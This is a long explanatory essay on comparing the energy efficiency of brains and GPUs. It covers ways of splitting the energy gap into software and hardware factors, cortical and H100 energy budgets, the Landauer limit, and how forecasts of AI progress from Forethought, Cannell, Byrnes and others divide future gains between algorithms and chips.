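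It isn't always obvious what counts as the same program, either. Before a large model can run, engineers decide how to divide it among the chips, how many requests to process at once and, in training, which intermediate results to store and which to recalculate. Karfakis and colleagues took the settings that used the least energy on A100s, then doubled the chip's memory capacity, memory speed or arithmetic speed, one at a time. With the settings unchanged, no upgrade saved more than 6% of the energy.

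When they searched for new settings to suit each upgraded chip, the savings rose to as much as 31%, and the best upgrade depended on the job. For training a model on 64 chips, doubling the memory capacity saved the most, 28%, partly because the chips could store results instead of recalculating them. For generating text, doubling the arithmetic speed saved 31% and doubling the memory speed saved 26%, because faster chips could serve larger groups of users without keeping them waiting too long. These are calculations for chips that don't exist, but they suggest that a buyer who tests a new chip with the old settings may well underestimate it.

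A buyer's ratio only works for programs that both machines can run, and brains and GPUs share almost none. The closest thing to a shared program is multiplication, where a person working by hand uses about 260 trillion times as much energy as a chip, but that doesn't mean neurons are that much worse than transistors.

### The best program for each machine

Finding new settings for each chip comes closer to a different question, which is how little energy each machine could use if it ran whatever suited it best. Write E\*(h) for the lowest energy that any algorithm needs to do the task on hardware h at the required quality. E\*(G) is the minimum for a GPU and E\*(N) the minimum for neurons. Multiplying and dividing the gap by both of them leaves it unchanged, which gives an exact split into three parts:

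gap = [E(T,G) ÷ E\*(G)] × [E\*(G) ÷ E\*(N)] × [E\*(N) ÷ E(B,N)]

The left factor compares today's software on silicon with the best possible software on silicon, so it can't be below 1. The middle factor compares the two kinds of hardware, each running its best program. The right factor compares the best possible algorithm for neurons with the brain's own, and it can't be above 1 because the brain can't use less energy than the minimum.

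The numbers in this table are invented, like those in the earlier four-cell table, and are consistent with it.

| Invented example | Energy for the task |
|---|---|
| Transformer on a GPU | 1,000 J |
| Best possible algorithm on a GPU | 10 J |
| Best possible algorithm on neurons | 0.5 J |
| Brain's algorithm on neurons | 1 J |

gap = (1,000 ÷ 10) × (10 ÷ 0.5) × (0.5 ÷ 1) = 100 × 20 × 0.5 = 1,000

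Better software alone could cut the GPU's energy use 100-fold, which would leave the brain 10 times more efficient. The brain also uses twice as much energy as it needs to, which halves the gap. If both machines ran their best programs, neurons would be 20 times more efficient than the GPU.

Starting from the brain and working back to the GPU gives the reciprocals of the same three factors. The two routes disagreed in the earlier table, but they can't here, because this split never moves a particular program from one machine to the other. The crossed energies in that table, 10,000 J and 1,000,000 J, could each be a hundred times larger without changing the result. They would matter only if one of them were lower than the assumed minimum.

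This split would help someone deciding what research to fund. In the example, better software for existing chips could cut energy use by at most a factor of 100. Moving to neuron-like hardware could cut it by a further factor of 20, but only with the best software for that hardware. An engineer who already had such hardware would look at the right-hand factor, which shows that copying the brain's algorithm exactly would waste half the energy.

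Multiplying the two software factors, 100 and 0.5, gives 50, which only compares how much room for improvement two programs have on two different machines. It doesn't mean the brain's algorithm is 50 times better, because there is no machine on which it has that advantage. The factor of 20 is not the energy saving from running today's software on different hardware, which could be far smaller or even a loss.

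This split depends on minima that nobody knows. Any working program puts an upper limit on the minimum for its own machine, so for the page of writing E\*(G) is at most 1,224 J and E\*(N) at most 36,000 J. Those limits don't constrain the hardware factor. It would be 0.034 if the transformer and the brain's algorithm both already used the least energy possible, lower if only the silicon software could improve, and higher if only the brain's algorithm could.

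The upper limits fall as people find better programs. If Google's answers were at least as good after better models cut energy use 23-fold, its software a year earlier must have used at least 23 times the minimum. The 31% saving that Karfakis and colleagues found also lowers the upper limit for a particular chip, but they searched only the settings for a given model, and a better algorithm could lie outside any such search.

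Setting a lower limit on E\* requires a proof that no program can use less energy than that limit. Existing proofs for textbook problems usually limit the number of steps, not the energy, and nobody has one for writing a page. The task also has to cover many possible requests, because the way to produce one particular page with the least energy is to print a stored copy.

### Where one machine's energy goes

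Other researchers list what a single machine uses its energy for, without comparing it to another. All the items are in joules, so they add up to the total in any order.

Levy and Calvert (2021) drew up such a budget for the cortex in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. Balasubramanian (2021) explains in *Brain power*, a commentary on their work, that communication means carrying information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain. Computation means turning inputs into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as estimating something from its inputs and encoding the estimate in the time between its spikes.

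A preprint of the paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives the two figures behind the ratio, 3.5 watts for long-distance communication and 0.1 watts for computation. Both include only energy that reaches the cells as ATP. If the neurons' computation used no energy, the 3.6-watt total would fall by less than 3%.

The ratio has changed with the accounting. The first version of the work, Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, gave 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20. Their division also differs from the usual one, which lists processes in the cell. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, estimated how many ions each process lets into a rat's neurons, then worked out how much ATP the cells need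 to pump them out again. They found that signalling energy in the cerebral cortex divides as follows:

| Process | Share of signalling energy |
|---|---|
| Currents through receptors on the receiving cell | 50% |
| Spikes | 21% |
| Keeping resting cells charged | 20% |
| Releasing transmitter | 5% |
| Recycling transmitter | 4% |

If we count spikes and the release and recycling of transmitter as communication, they come to 30% of the total. Receptor currents are half the total. One could argue that these currents are how a neuron computes, since their sum determines whether it fires, and computation would then use more energy than communication. But one could also argue that they are the last step in delivering the message, which would raise communication to 80%. The two studies cover different species, rats and humans, and estimate the flows differently, but the label given to receptor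 currents can by itself determine whether computation or communication looks larger.

New measurements can also change the size of the items. An influential budget from 2001 gave spikes 47% of the signalling energy. It used a figure from squid, in which a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium. In mammalian cortical neurons, a spike lets in only 24% more than the minimum, so Howarth and colleagues cut spikes' share to 21%.

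*AMMA* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a comparable budget for an H100 computing attention over long texts for Qwen3-235B, a large language model, one request at a time.

| Where the power goes | Watts |
|---|---|
| Static power, which the chip draws even without work | 125 |
| Memory chips beside the processor | under 200 |
| On-chip network, cache and control circuits | about 370 |
| Whole chip | 693 |

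The arithmetic units were less than 5% busy, while the cache used 130 watts. In a related test with longer texts, the cache held the number the chip needed less than 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues measured the total power but relied partly on a model for the breakdown, and they were arguing for a rival chip that has no such cache.

A chip's energy budget depends on the program it runs. *RPU* (2026) reports that an H100 drew only 34% of its rated power, about 240 watts, while generating text for a small number of users, and 90% while reading prompts. The chip used about a third of its memory bandwidth during generation, compared with over 90% in Yu and colleagues' test.

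Sharing fetches among users changes the balance between arithmetic and data movement even more. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, estimate an H100's energy mainly from two coefficients, 0.52 picojoules (pJ) for each 16-bit FLOP and 11.68 pJ for each bit that travels from memory:

energy = 0.52 pJ × number of FLOP + 11.68 pJ × number of bits moved

Fetching one 16-bit weight therefore takes 187 pJ, and the multiply-accumulate that uses it takes about 1 pJ. With a single user, memory uses 180 times as much energy as arithmetic. If five users share each fetch, the ratio falls to 36, close to Levy and Calvert's 35. With 180 users, memory and arithmetic use the same amount. The match at five users is a coincidence, so similar ratios in a cortex and a chip are poor evidence that the two work alike.

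The kind of arithmetic matters too. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a figure that fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Some of the arithmetic may also be useless, because a GPU multiplies in blocks of fixed size and fills the empty places with zeros. An A100 that generates text for very few users can do up to 64 times as many FLOP as the task needs, according to Karfakis and colleagues. An energy budget would normally list all of those FLOP as computation.

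Budgets are most useful to a chip designer choosing which part to improve. By Yu and colleagues' figures, halving the memory's power would save less than 100 of the 693 watts on this program. But removing an item doesn't always save the energy listed beside it. Karfakis and colleagues modelled 726 possible systems with memory stacked on the processor. The best one for generating text had no shared cache, but the best one for training kept a quarter of the A100's shared cache, because without it memory traffic would have grown 2.6-fold.

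How far a signal has to travel depends on both the algorithm and the hardware, as with the wires on Mead's chips. So we can't treat "computation" as the algorithm and "communication" as the hardware, or work out from either budget how much of the energy gap comes from the brain's algorithm.

### Distance from a physical floor

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit can be in one of two states. Erasing it puts it into a fixed state, say 0, whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. This lowers the entropy of the bit, a measure of how many states it could be in, by k × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. At temperature T, that means giving off heat:

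Landauer limit = k × T × ln 2

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 2.8 × 10^-21 J at 20 °C (293 kelvin) and 3.0 × 10^-21 J at body temperature (310 kelvin). An H100 uses about 190 million times the 20 °C limit on one 16-bit FLOP.

The limit applies only to erasing information. A computer that never discarded any, and so could run every step backwards, would not be subject to it, though nobody has built a practical one. To find the limit for a task, we therefore have to decide which erasures the task requires.

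If each of the 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP used for the chatbot's page has to discard one 4-bit result, the floor is 1.3 × 10^-4 J, and the 1,224 J that the chatbot used is about 9 million times higher. But a different method might not need those FLOP. With about 100,000 possible tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a 500-token page takes 8,500 bits. If the only unavoidable erasure is clearing the last page from memory to make room for the next, the floor is 2.4 × 10^-17 J. The same chip, using the same 1,224 J, is then 5 × 10^19 times above the floor.

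Estimates for the brain have the same problem. In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (2026) put its floor at 2.37 watts, which they offer only as a rough reference. That is not far below the 3 watts or so that they say the brain uses for computing and communicating. At body temperature, 2.37 watts is enough to erase 128 bits, or two 64-bit numbers, per operation at the 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s they attribute to the brain. With Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and the same 128 bits, the floor falls to 0.4 milliwatts, and 3 watts is about 8,000 times as much. Levy and Calvert, using their own definition of what a neuron computes, find that a neuron uses 10^8 times the physical minimum energy per bit.

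One could try to turn the floor into a split between algorithm and hardware by counting the bits each system erases:

gap = [bits the chip erases ÷ bits the brain erases] × [chip's joules per bit ÷ brain's joules per bit]

This is the same as the operation count, with bits in place of FLOP, and the split still depends on a number nobody can observe. Using one floor for both systems avoids this problem, but the ratio of their distances from it is then just the whole gap, not separated into algorithm and hardware.

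The Landauer limit helps answer the narrower question of whether a kind of hardware has room to improve over the very long run. It shows someone planning decades of research on conventional chips that an H100 uses many orders of magnitude more energy per FLOP than the physical minimum for erasing a few bits. It also rules out any proposed device that would erase bits with less energy than that minimum.

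Engineers can't expect to save all of that energy, because real devices also use energy to move signals, work quickly and avoid errors, which the limit leaves out. A designer planning the next chip would learn more from the limits of a particular technique, although those can change with the technique. For example, the limit that Hasler and Marr foresaw applied to digital chips, and they thought that analog circuits with 10-nanometre features could match biology.

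## How does the choice of split change forecasts for chips and software?

Many forecasts of AI progress use the brain as a benchmark. The brain runs on 20 watts and learns its skills in about 30 years, so if a machine needs far more energy or training, engineers can presumably still improve it. To predict whether the improvement will come from software or chips, forecasters have to split the gap between brain and machine into a part for each. Most do this briefly, using one round number for the brain, and that number has a large effect on the result.

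### Twelve orders of magnitude from software

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, gives separate estimates of how far better software, better chips and more chips could each raise effective compute. If a new method trains an equally good model with a tenth of the FLOP, a run of 10^25 FLOP with that method counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Forethought estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude and better chips about 6, of which the present kind of chip could deliver about 2.

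Forethought's estimate of how far software could improve starts with a person's lifetime learning, which it puts at 10^24 FLOP. A brain would do that much in 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) at 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range. Forethought compares this with the 10^29 FLOP it expected the training of GPT-6, which did not exist in March 2025, to take. That figure assumes training compute would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a FLOP in GPT-6 were as useful as a FLOP in a brain, GPT-6 would learn 5 orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders for ways software could learn better than people do, for a total of 9 to 15 with a midpoint of 12.

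OpenAI began to release a GPT-6 in September 2026, but 10^29 FLOP is still only the 2025 guess for its training, and a model's name does not determine how much computation went into it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that GPT-4's training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the guess is 5,000 times as large. At the energy efficiency implied by GPT-4's reported 7,200 MWh, such a run would use 36 million MWh, or 4 gigawatts for a year. Chips ten times more efficient would reduce that to 400 megawatts. Each factor of ten by which the real run falls short of 10^29 FLOP removes one order of magnitude from the 5, so a GPT-6 trained on 10^27 FLOP would leave 3, and the software total would be 10.

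The comparison also treats one person's education as equivalent to GPT-6's training. A large language model learns law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages in a single training run, which no person does in a lifetime. Some of the 5 orders of magnitude may therefore come from how much more the model learns, and better software could not remove that part.

### The brain's operation count returns

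Forethought's figure of 10^24 FLOP depends on the brain's FLOP-equivalent, so the table repeats the calculation with the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's range. It also splits the energy gap for training. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, a training run of 10^29 FLOP uses 10^16 J, while a brain uses 2 × 10^10 J in 10^9 seconds, so the gap is a factor of 500,000, or 5.7 orders of magnitude. Columns after the second are in orders of magnitude.

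| Brain's FLOP-equivalent | FLOP in a lifetime | Software's part of the gap | Chips' part of the gap | Whole gap | Forethought's total for software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 | 7 | −1.3 | 5.7 | 11 to 17 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | 5 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 9 to 15 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 | 3 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 7 to 13 |

As in the page-of-writing example, the whole gap stays the same and only the split changes. But the last column also changes, and it shouldn't, because the distance from today's software to the best possible software doesn't depend on the brain. We can write that distance as the sum of the distance from today's software to the brain and the distance from the brain to the best possible software. A lower count for the brain increases the first distance and reduces the second by the same amount, so the count cancels. It doesn't cancel in Forethought's sum, because the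 4 to 10 orders of magnitude used for the second distance come from a list of ways to improve on human learning, which doesn't change with the brain's count. Any error in the count therefore becomes an equal error in the total.

The split also changes if we count bytes moved to and from memory instead of FLOP. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell puts a 30-year human "training run" at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, which would put Forethought's 5 orders of magnitude between 4 and 6. He adds that the brain moves 10^23 to 10^25 bytes to and from memory in that time. GPUs do 100 to 1,000 FLOP for every byte they can move, so GPT-4 probably moved fewer bytes than a brain does in a lifetime, even though it used more FLOP. If Forethought had counted bytes, its 5 orders of magnitude would have been 2 or 3, and the rest would have counted as a weakness of the chips.

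### What goes into "software"

Davidson and Houlden explain the range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They ask how much AI could improve through software alone once it can replace every human researcher at an AI company. They assume that training such a system takes 10^28 FLOP, 4 orders of magnitude more than the computation in a human lifetime, and widen this gap to 2 to 6 orders because both numbers are uncertain. They then list what could make AI learn more efficiently than a person.

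| Improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| More data than a person takes in | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Communicating by faster means than language | 3 to 10 |

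The factors multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden think the top end looks extreme and may count some gains twice, so they cut it to 10. With that cut, their total for software is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Little of this involves algorithms in the sense of procedures that turn inputs into outputs. The first three rows concern data and account for 2 of the 4 orders of magnitude at the low end and 8.5 of the 14 at the high end. A better learning algorithm contributes 0.5 to 1.5 orders.

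The largest row depends on Chinchilla scaling, a rule for transformers that recommends about 20 tokens of text per weight. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but, if it takes in one item a second, sees only 10^9 items in 30 years, so by this rule it has far too little data for its size. Davidson and Houlden warn that the best ratio for a brain might be completely different. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell counts bits instead of items and estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits over a lifetime, mostly through the eyes, which is about as many as the synapses can store. By that count, most of the gain in the largest row could disappear.

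The row for physical constraints could equally be counted as hardware. Signals in a brain travel slowly over physical distances, a brain can't use one stored weight in several places, and each synapse changes based on nearby activity. Davidson and Houlden attribute up to a factor of 100 to software for escaping these limits, but a transformer escapes them only because it runs on a chip. They acknowledge that the first chips to run such systems will have their own constraints, such as memory access, and that evolution could adapt the brain's hardware and software to each other.

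Their model of how quickly progress could go uses another split. They assume that half of recent AI progress came from more computation and half from better software, so making three years of progress in one year would take six years' worth of software progress. They think there is about a 60% chance of this once AI has automated the research, and about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one. If software's share had been a third, three years of progress would take nine years' worth of software progress, and the probabilities would be lower.

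Davidson and Houlden do allow for one interaction between software and computation. They think researchers may find easy gains each time their machines reach a new size. Epoch estimates that the efficiency of training image classifiers doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI's estimate, which holds performance fixed, is 16 months. Because Davidson and Houlden's scenario holds the machines fixed, they multiply their estimate of the returns to software research by 9/16, the ratio of the two doubling times.

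Nobody could carry out the old-software runs that these forecasts use for comparison. In Davidson and Houlden's forecast, a 10^28 FLOP run with the best possible software would match a run of 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP with the software of the time. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, even the low figure would take more energy than the world uses in a year, and the high one would take as much as the Sun gives off in about seven hours.

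### Adding software to chips

Forethought measures chips in FLOP per joule, starting from today's 10^13. For chips of the present kind, it cites an Epoch AI estimate that about a 200-fold improvement (2.3 orders of magnitude) remains. For the longer run, it uses the Landauer limit, at which one joule can erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one discards at least 8 bits, and Forethought assumes 10 to cover the intermediate steps. This gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude above today.

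Ten bits is a low allowance, since an ordinary 8-bit multiplier produces 64 intermediate one-bit products. Carlsmith's range for an ideal 20-watt computer implies a limit 4.7 to 7.5 orders of magnitude above today's chips.

To combine the gains, Forethought says we can "simply add up the limits", which gives 18 orders for software and chips together. Using far more energy for computing adds another 5 orders on Earth, or 14 if space-based solar panels could capture all of the Sun's output. The formula behind this is

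effective compute = energy used × FLOP per joule × software efficiency

The three terms multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. This is correct for any particular algorithm on any particular chip. Adding the separate limits is a different matter, because the algorithm that needs the fewest FLOP may not be one that a chip can run at its lowest energy per FLOP. If F is the number of FLOP and e the joules per FLOP, then for every combination

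F × e ≥ (lowest possible F) × (lowest possible e)

The 18 orders of magnitude are therefore an upper limit, which real machines reach only if one combination has both minimums. Present machines often fall well short of that. The whole-brain simulation on LineShine, for instance, reached only about 1% of the machine's peak. If the best learning algorithm ran at as small a fraction of peak, the gain would be 2 orders smaller.

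The hardware and software limits may also conflict. A chip close to the Landauer limit would probably have to keep its weights beside its arithmetic units, as a brain does, because moving data takes so much energy. But part of the software gain comes from escaping the brain's constraints, including its inability to share weights. Getting the last orders of magnitude of efficiency from the chip might therefore mean giving up some of the 3- to 100-fold software gain.

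The inequality applies only to machines that compute with FLOPs, so an analog machine such as the silicon retina could in principle use less energy than the lowest F times the lowest e.

Comparing software with conventional chips is safer. Forethought's total for software is at least 7 orders of magnitude in every row of the earlier table, compared with 2.3 for chips of the present kind. Someone deciding where to spend money over the next ten years would therefore reach the same conclusion whichever figure they used for the brain, provided they believed the list of improvements on human learning. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* does not, and expects only 1 to 3 orders from software before progress has to wait for slow and expensive changes in hardware.

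### No room past the brain

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) reaches a much lower figure for chips. He reasons that if the brain were 6 orders of magnitude from practical physical limits, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after AI matched the brain. If the brain is close to those limits, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match it.

Cannell's evidence that the brain is close to the physical limit on energy efficiency comes from wires. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use roughly the energy of one reliable bit to pass the signal on. That comes to 100 femtojoules (fJ) per bit per millimetre at 1 volt, or about 10 fJ at a tenth of a volt with heavy error correction. Real chips fall in about this range. Multiplying the energy per bit per millimetre by the brain's total wiring length and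 about 10 bits a second gives about 1 watt, within a factor of ten or so of what the brain uses on signalling.

Cannell estimates that each switch of a GPU transistor uses a few hundred electrons when one might be enough, which leaves room for a 100-fold improvement in energy efficiency, or closer to 10-fold after counting the wires. He also cites a detailed model of the smallest possible conventional transistors, in which a GPU would have 100 times today's density but only about 3 times the energy efficiency. His range for conventional chips is therefore about 3-fold to 100-fold, somewhat below Epoch's 200-fold and far below Forethought's million-fold. Forethought's figure counts only the bits that arithmetic erases and leaves out the wires, which Cannell thinks use most of the energy.

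For further gains, Cannell expects chips to become more like brains, storing the weights where the arithmetic happens. He thinks such hardware, with better software, could eventually run a brain-sized AI on about 10 watts.

One reply to Cannell is that thinking may not need all of the brain's synaptic events. A machine that needed fewer could then use less energy than a brain without breaking any of his limits.

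Cannell argues that the brain's algorithms are efficient too, at least for vision. People recognise a scene in 0.1 to 1 second, and each step between brain areas takes about 0.01 seconds, so recognition takes between a dozen and a hundred steps. Artificial networks trained on natural images develop early layers that respond to the same simple features as the brain's first visual area. This is decent evidence that early vision is well designed, but much weaker evidence about writing, planning or science. Cannell leaves the efficiency of learned methods out of his analysis.

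Another reply is that energy is a small part of the cost. An AI that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is less than most workers in rich countries earn, and the chips would cost far more than their electricity. A company could therefore run AI far more capable than people on very inefficient hardware. This is a strong objection to using energy efficiency to predict when AI will match people, but a weaker one to using it to predict how much AI the world could run, because a billion such systems would need 20 terawatts, about six times the world's electricity production. Energy also matters a great deal in a robot that carries its own battery.

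The third dispute is about the physics. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the result of a contest for the best technical criticism of Cannell's essay. Steven Byrnes, one of the four winners, objected to treating a wire as a row of nanometre-long tiles that each hold a separate bit. He argued that if the voltage at one end of a 0.1 mm wire rises over 0.1 nanoseconds, the whole wire rises with it. Its parts are never at different voltages, so there are no separate bits to copy along the wire, and the Landauer limit doesn't apply to each nanometre.

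Another winner, spxtr, gave the counterexample of sending 1 watt of signal into 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. About nine-tenths of the signal turns to heat, but by the standard formula for the most data a noisy channel can carry, the cable could still deliver 160 billion bits a second. The loss is then about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower bound. Reading so much data from such a signal would be hard in practice, and a thick cable can't fit inside a chip, but the example shows that 10 fJ is not a physical limit. spxtr thinks ordinary chips use 10 to 100 fJ because of many engineering constraints, which engineers might be able to change.

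The organiser had sympathised with Cannell's views and even given a talk on them, but became much more sceptical. He judged the tile model "likely invalid", though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He calls himself a layman and awarded the prizes for new and substantial arguments, so the result is not a judgement by physicists. It still weakens the claim that wires are near a hard limit, and therefore the forecast that chips have little room left to improve.

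### One gaming GPU

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects nearly all the remaining gains to come from a new algorithm. He guesses that human-level AI will need about one consumer gaming GPU to run at human speed, and that the same GPU will be enough to train it. He estimates that training will take a thousandth of the compute that large language models took in 2022. Training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Spread over 10^9 seconds, this is 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

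Byrnes doesn't think language models will reach human-level intelligence. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and he offers the human cortex as proof that it exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, the instructions for building it fit in a fairly small genome, and the same design let people invent farming, computers and rockets. When asked why nobody has found such an algorithm already, he replies that it also took people a long time to put wheels on suitcases.

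His numbers come from his 2023 post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He assumes the brain has 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic events a second and counts each as one FLOP. He thinks running the brain's algorithm directly, instead of simulating neurons, could save a further factor of perhaps 100, though he says he doesn't justify this factor. He puts a 75% chance on a single RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, being enough for AGI. The median estimate for a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus at the time was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than 1,000 times his.

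He later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to reproduce every detail of its behaviour struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster. Emulators that only needed to run the games well enough had worked on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, so the faithful copy needed a PC about 100 times as fast. The example illustrates well how much computing power detail requires, but the people who wrote the practical emulators knew how the console worked.

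At the speed an RTX 4090 reached on neuroscientists' square-millimetre model, simulating the whole human cortex would take about 57,000 of these cards, but Byrnes expects one to be enough. The brain's knowledge would also have to fit in the card's memory. He estimates that a person has learned at most about 100 billion incompressible bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. Olin-Ammentorp's estimate of what the synapses can hold is about 5,000 to 50,000 times larger.

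The cortex proves that an efficient algorithm exists for neurons. Byrnes's argument depends on the same algorithm being efficient on a GPU, which nobody has tested. He acknowledges that one kind of hardware may suit an algorithm far better than another, but thinks the difference may partly favour chips. He thinks the cerebellum, which has half or more of the brain's neurons, mostly works around the slowness of nerve signals, a problem chips don't have. Even if he is right about everything, a gaming GPU draws about 450 watts, so a brain working at the same speed would still use about 20 times less energy.

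Byrnes and Forethought disagree less about the size of the gains than it seems. Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is 6.7 orders of magnitude below the run that Forethought assumed for GPT-6, a smaller gain than Forethought's 9 to 15 orders of magnitude. They differ over whether software achieves these gains through many small improvements or one discovery.

### New hardware first

Researchers who work on neuromorphic chips tend to think the hardware has to change before the brain's methods can save much energy. Chiel and colleagues write that energy efficiency depends on both software and hardware. Many of the mechanisms they recommend, such as sending signals only when something happens and leaving most of the network silent, would help little on GPUs and TPUs, which were designed for other kinds of programs. They call for large investments in hardware built for these mechanisms from the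 start.

In terms of the four energies, they expect a large interaction, with the brain's methods saving little energy on a GPU and a great deal on the right hardware. Evidence from spiking networks fits the expectation about GPUs. To support the expectation about the right hardware, they compare a GPU, whose energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons, with a brain, whose energy use grows in proportion to that number. If every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, doubling both layers makes four times as many connections, but a cortical neuron receives around 10,000 inputs however large the brain is. Mixture-of-experts models reduce this difference, even on GPUs.

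Chiel and colleagues also cite a calculation that imitating the human brain on present hardware would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. They say energy use makes it very likely impossible to run Agent 4, the superintelligent AI in the popular scenario *AI 2027*, about AI that automates AI research, on current chips. The calculation started from a Swiss project to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. It applies to an AI that has to imitate cells at that level, but Agent 4 descends from today's language models, which don't imitate cells. Mead's missed forecast of 10 megawatts is another reason for caution here.

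### How fast software has improved

Past rates of progress suggest how long these gains might take. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for language models halved every eight months, and at that rate 12 orders of magnitude would take 27 years. Epoch found that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 rose by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, the largest gain that Davidson and Houlden know of. At that rate, 12 orders would take 18 years. Efficiency for image classifiers at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months, and at that rate 12 orders would take 53 years.

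Chips have also improved quickly. If Nvidia's chips kept gaining energy efficiency at the rate Dally reports, they would use up Epoch's remaining factor of 200 in about nine years. That rate probably won't last, because much of the gain came from shorter number formats, which have few bits left to cut.

The rate for software depends on what a forecaster counts. Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes that software doubles every three months because their measure also includes the benefits of smarter and faster models. They convert these benefits into an equivalent number of extra copies. Both rates could be right, but a forecaster can't combine the distance to the limit under one measure with the rate under the other.

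These rates also come from years when computing budgets grew enormously. Software and hardware together raised effective training compute about tenfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the biggest software gains grow with the budget, so if the budget stopped growing, software progress might slow too.

### What would count against each forecast

| Forecast | Where the gains come from | What it assumes | What would count against it |
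|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 12 orders from software, 2 to 6 from chips | The best algorithm also runs at the chip's lowest energy per FLOP | New algorithms that save many FLOP but little energy |
| Davidson and Houlden | 6 to 16 orders from software on fixed machines | People learn inefficiently, largely for lack of data | Gains from better data that run out while models still need far more than 10^24 FLOP |
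| *Brain Efficiency* | Little from chips once they match the brain | Thinking needs the brain's operations, and wires can't get much better | On-chip wires that use far less than 10 fJ per bit per millimetre |
| Byrnes | Nearly all from one new algorithm | The brain's algorithm runs cheaply on a GPU | Someone works out the algorithm and it still needs thousands of GPUs |
| Chiel and colleagues | Algorithm and hardware together | Brain-like methods save little on GPUs | Sparse, event-driven models that cut a GPU's measured energy many times over |

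Engineers could test the last forecast now by running a sparse model and an ordinary one of equal quality on the same GPU and measuring the power each draws at the socket. Byrnes's forecast can't be proved wrong until someone understands the cortex, which he thinks could take 5 to 25 years.

Davidson and Houlden's main assumption is harder to test, but it can be tested. A laboratory could give a research team a fixed set of chips for several years and record how good a model the team can train each year. If the models improved about as fast as the software trends measured while budgets were growing, then software progress doesn't depend much on bigger machines. If they improved much more slowly, part of what researchers have called software progress would come from the interaction between software and bigger machines.
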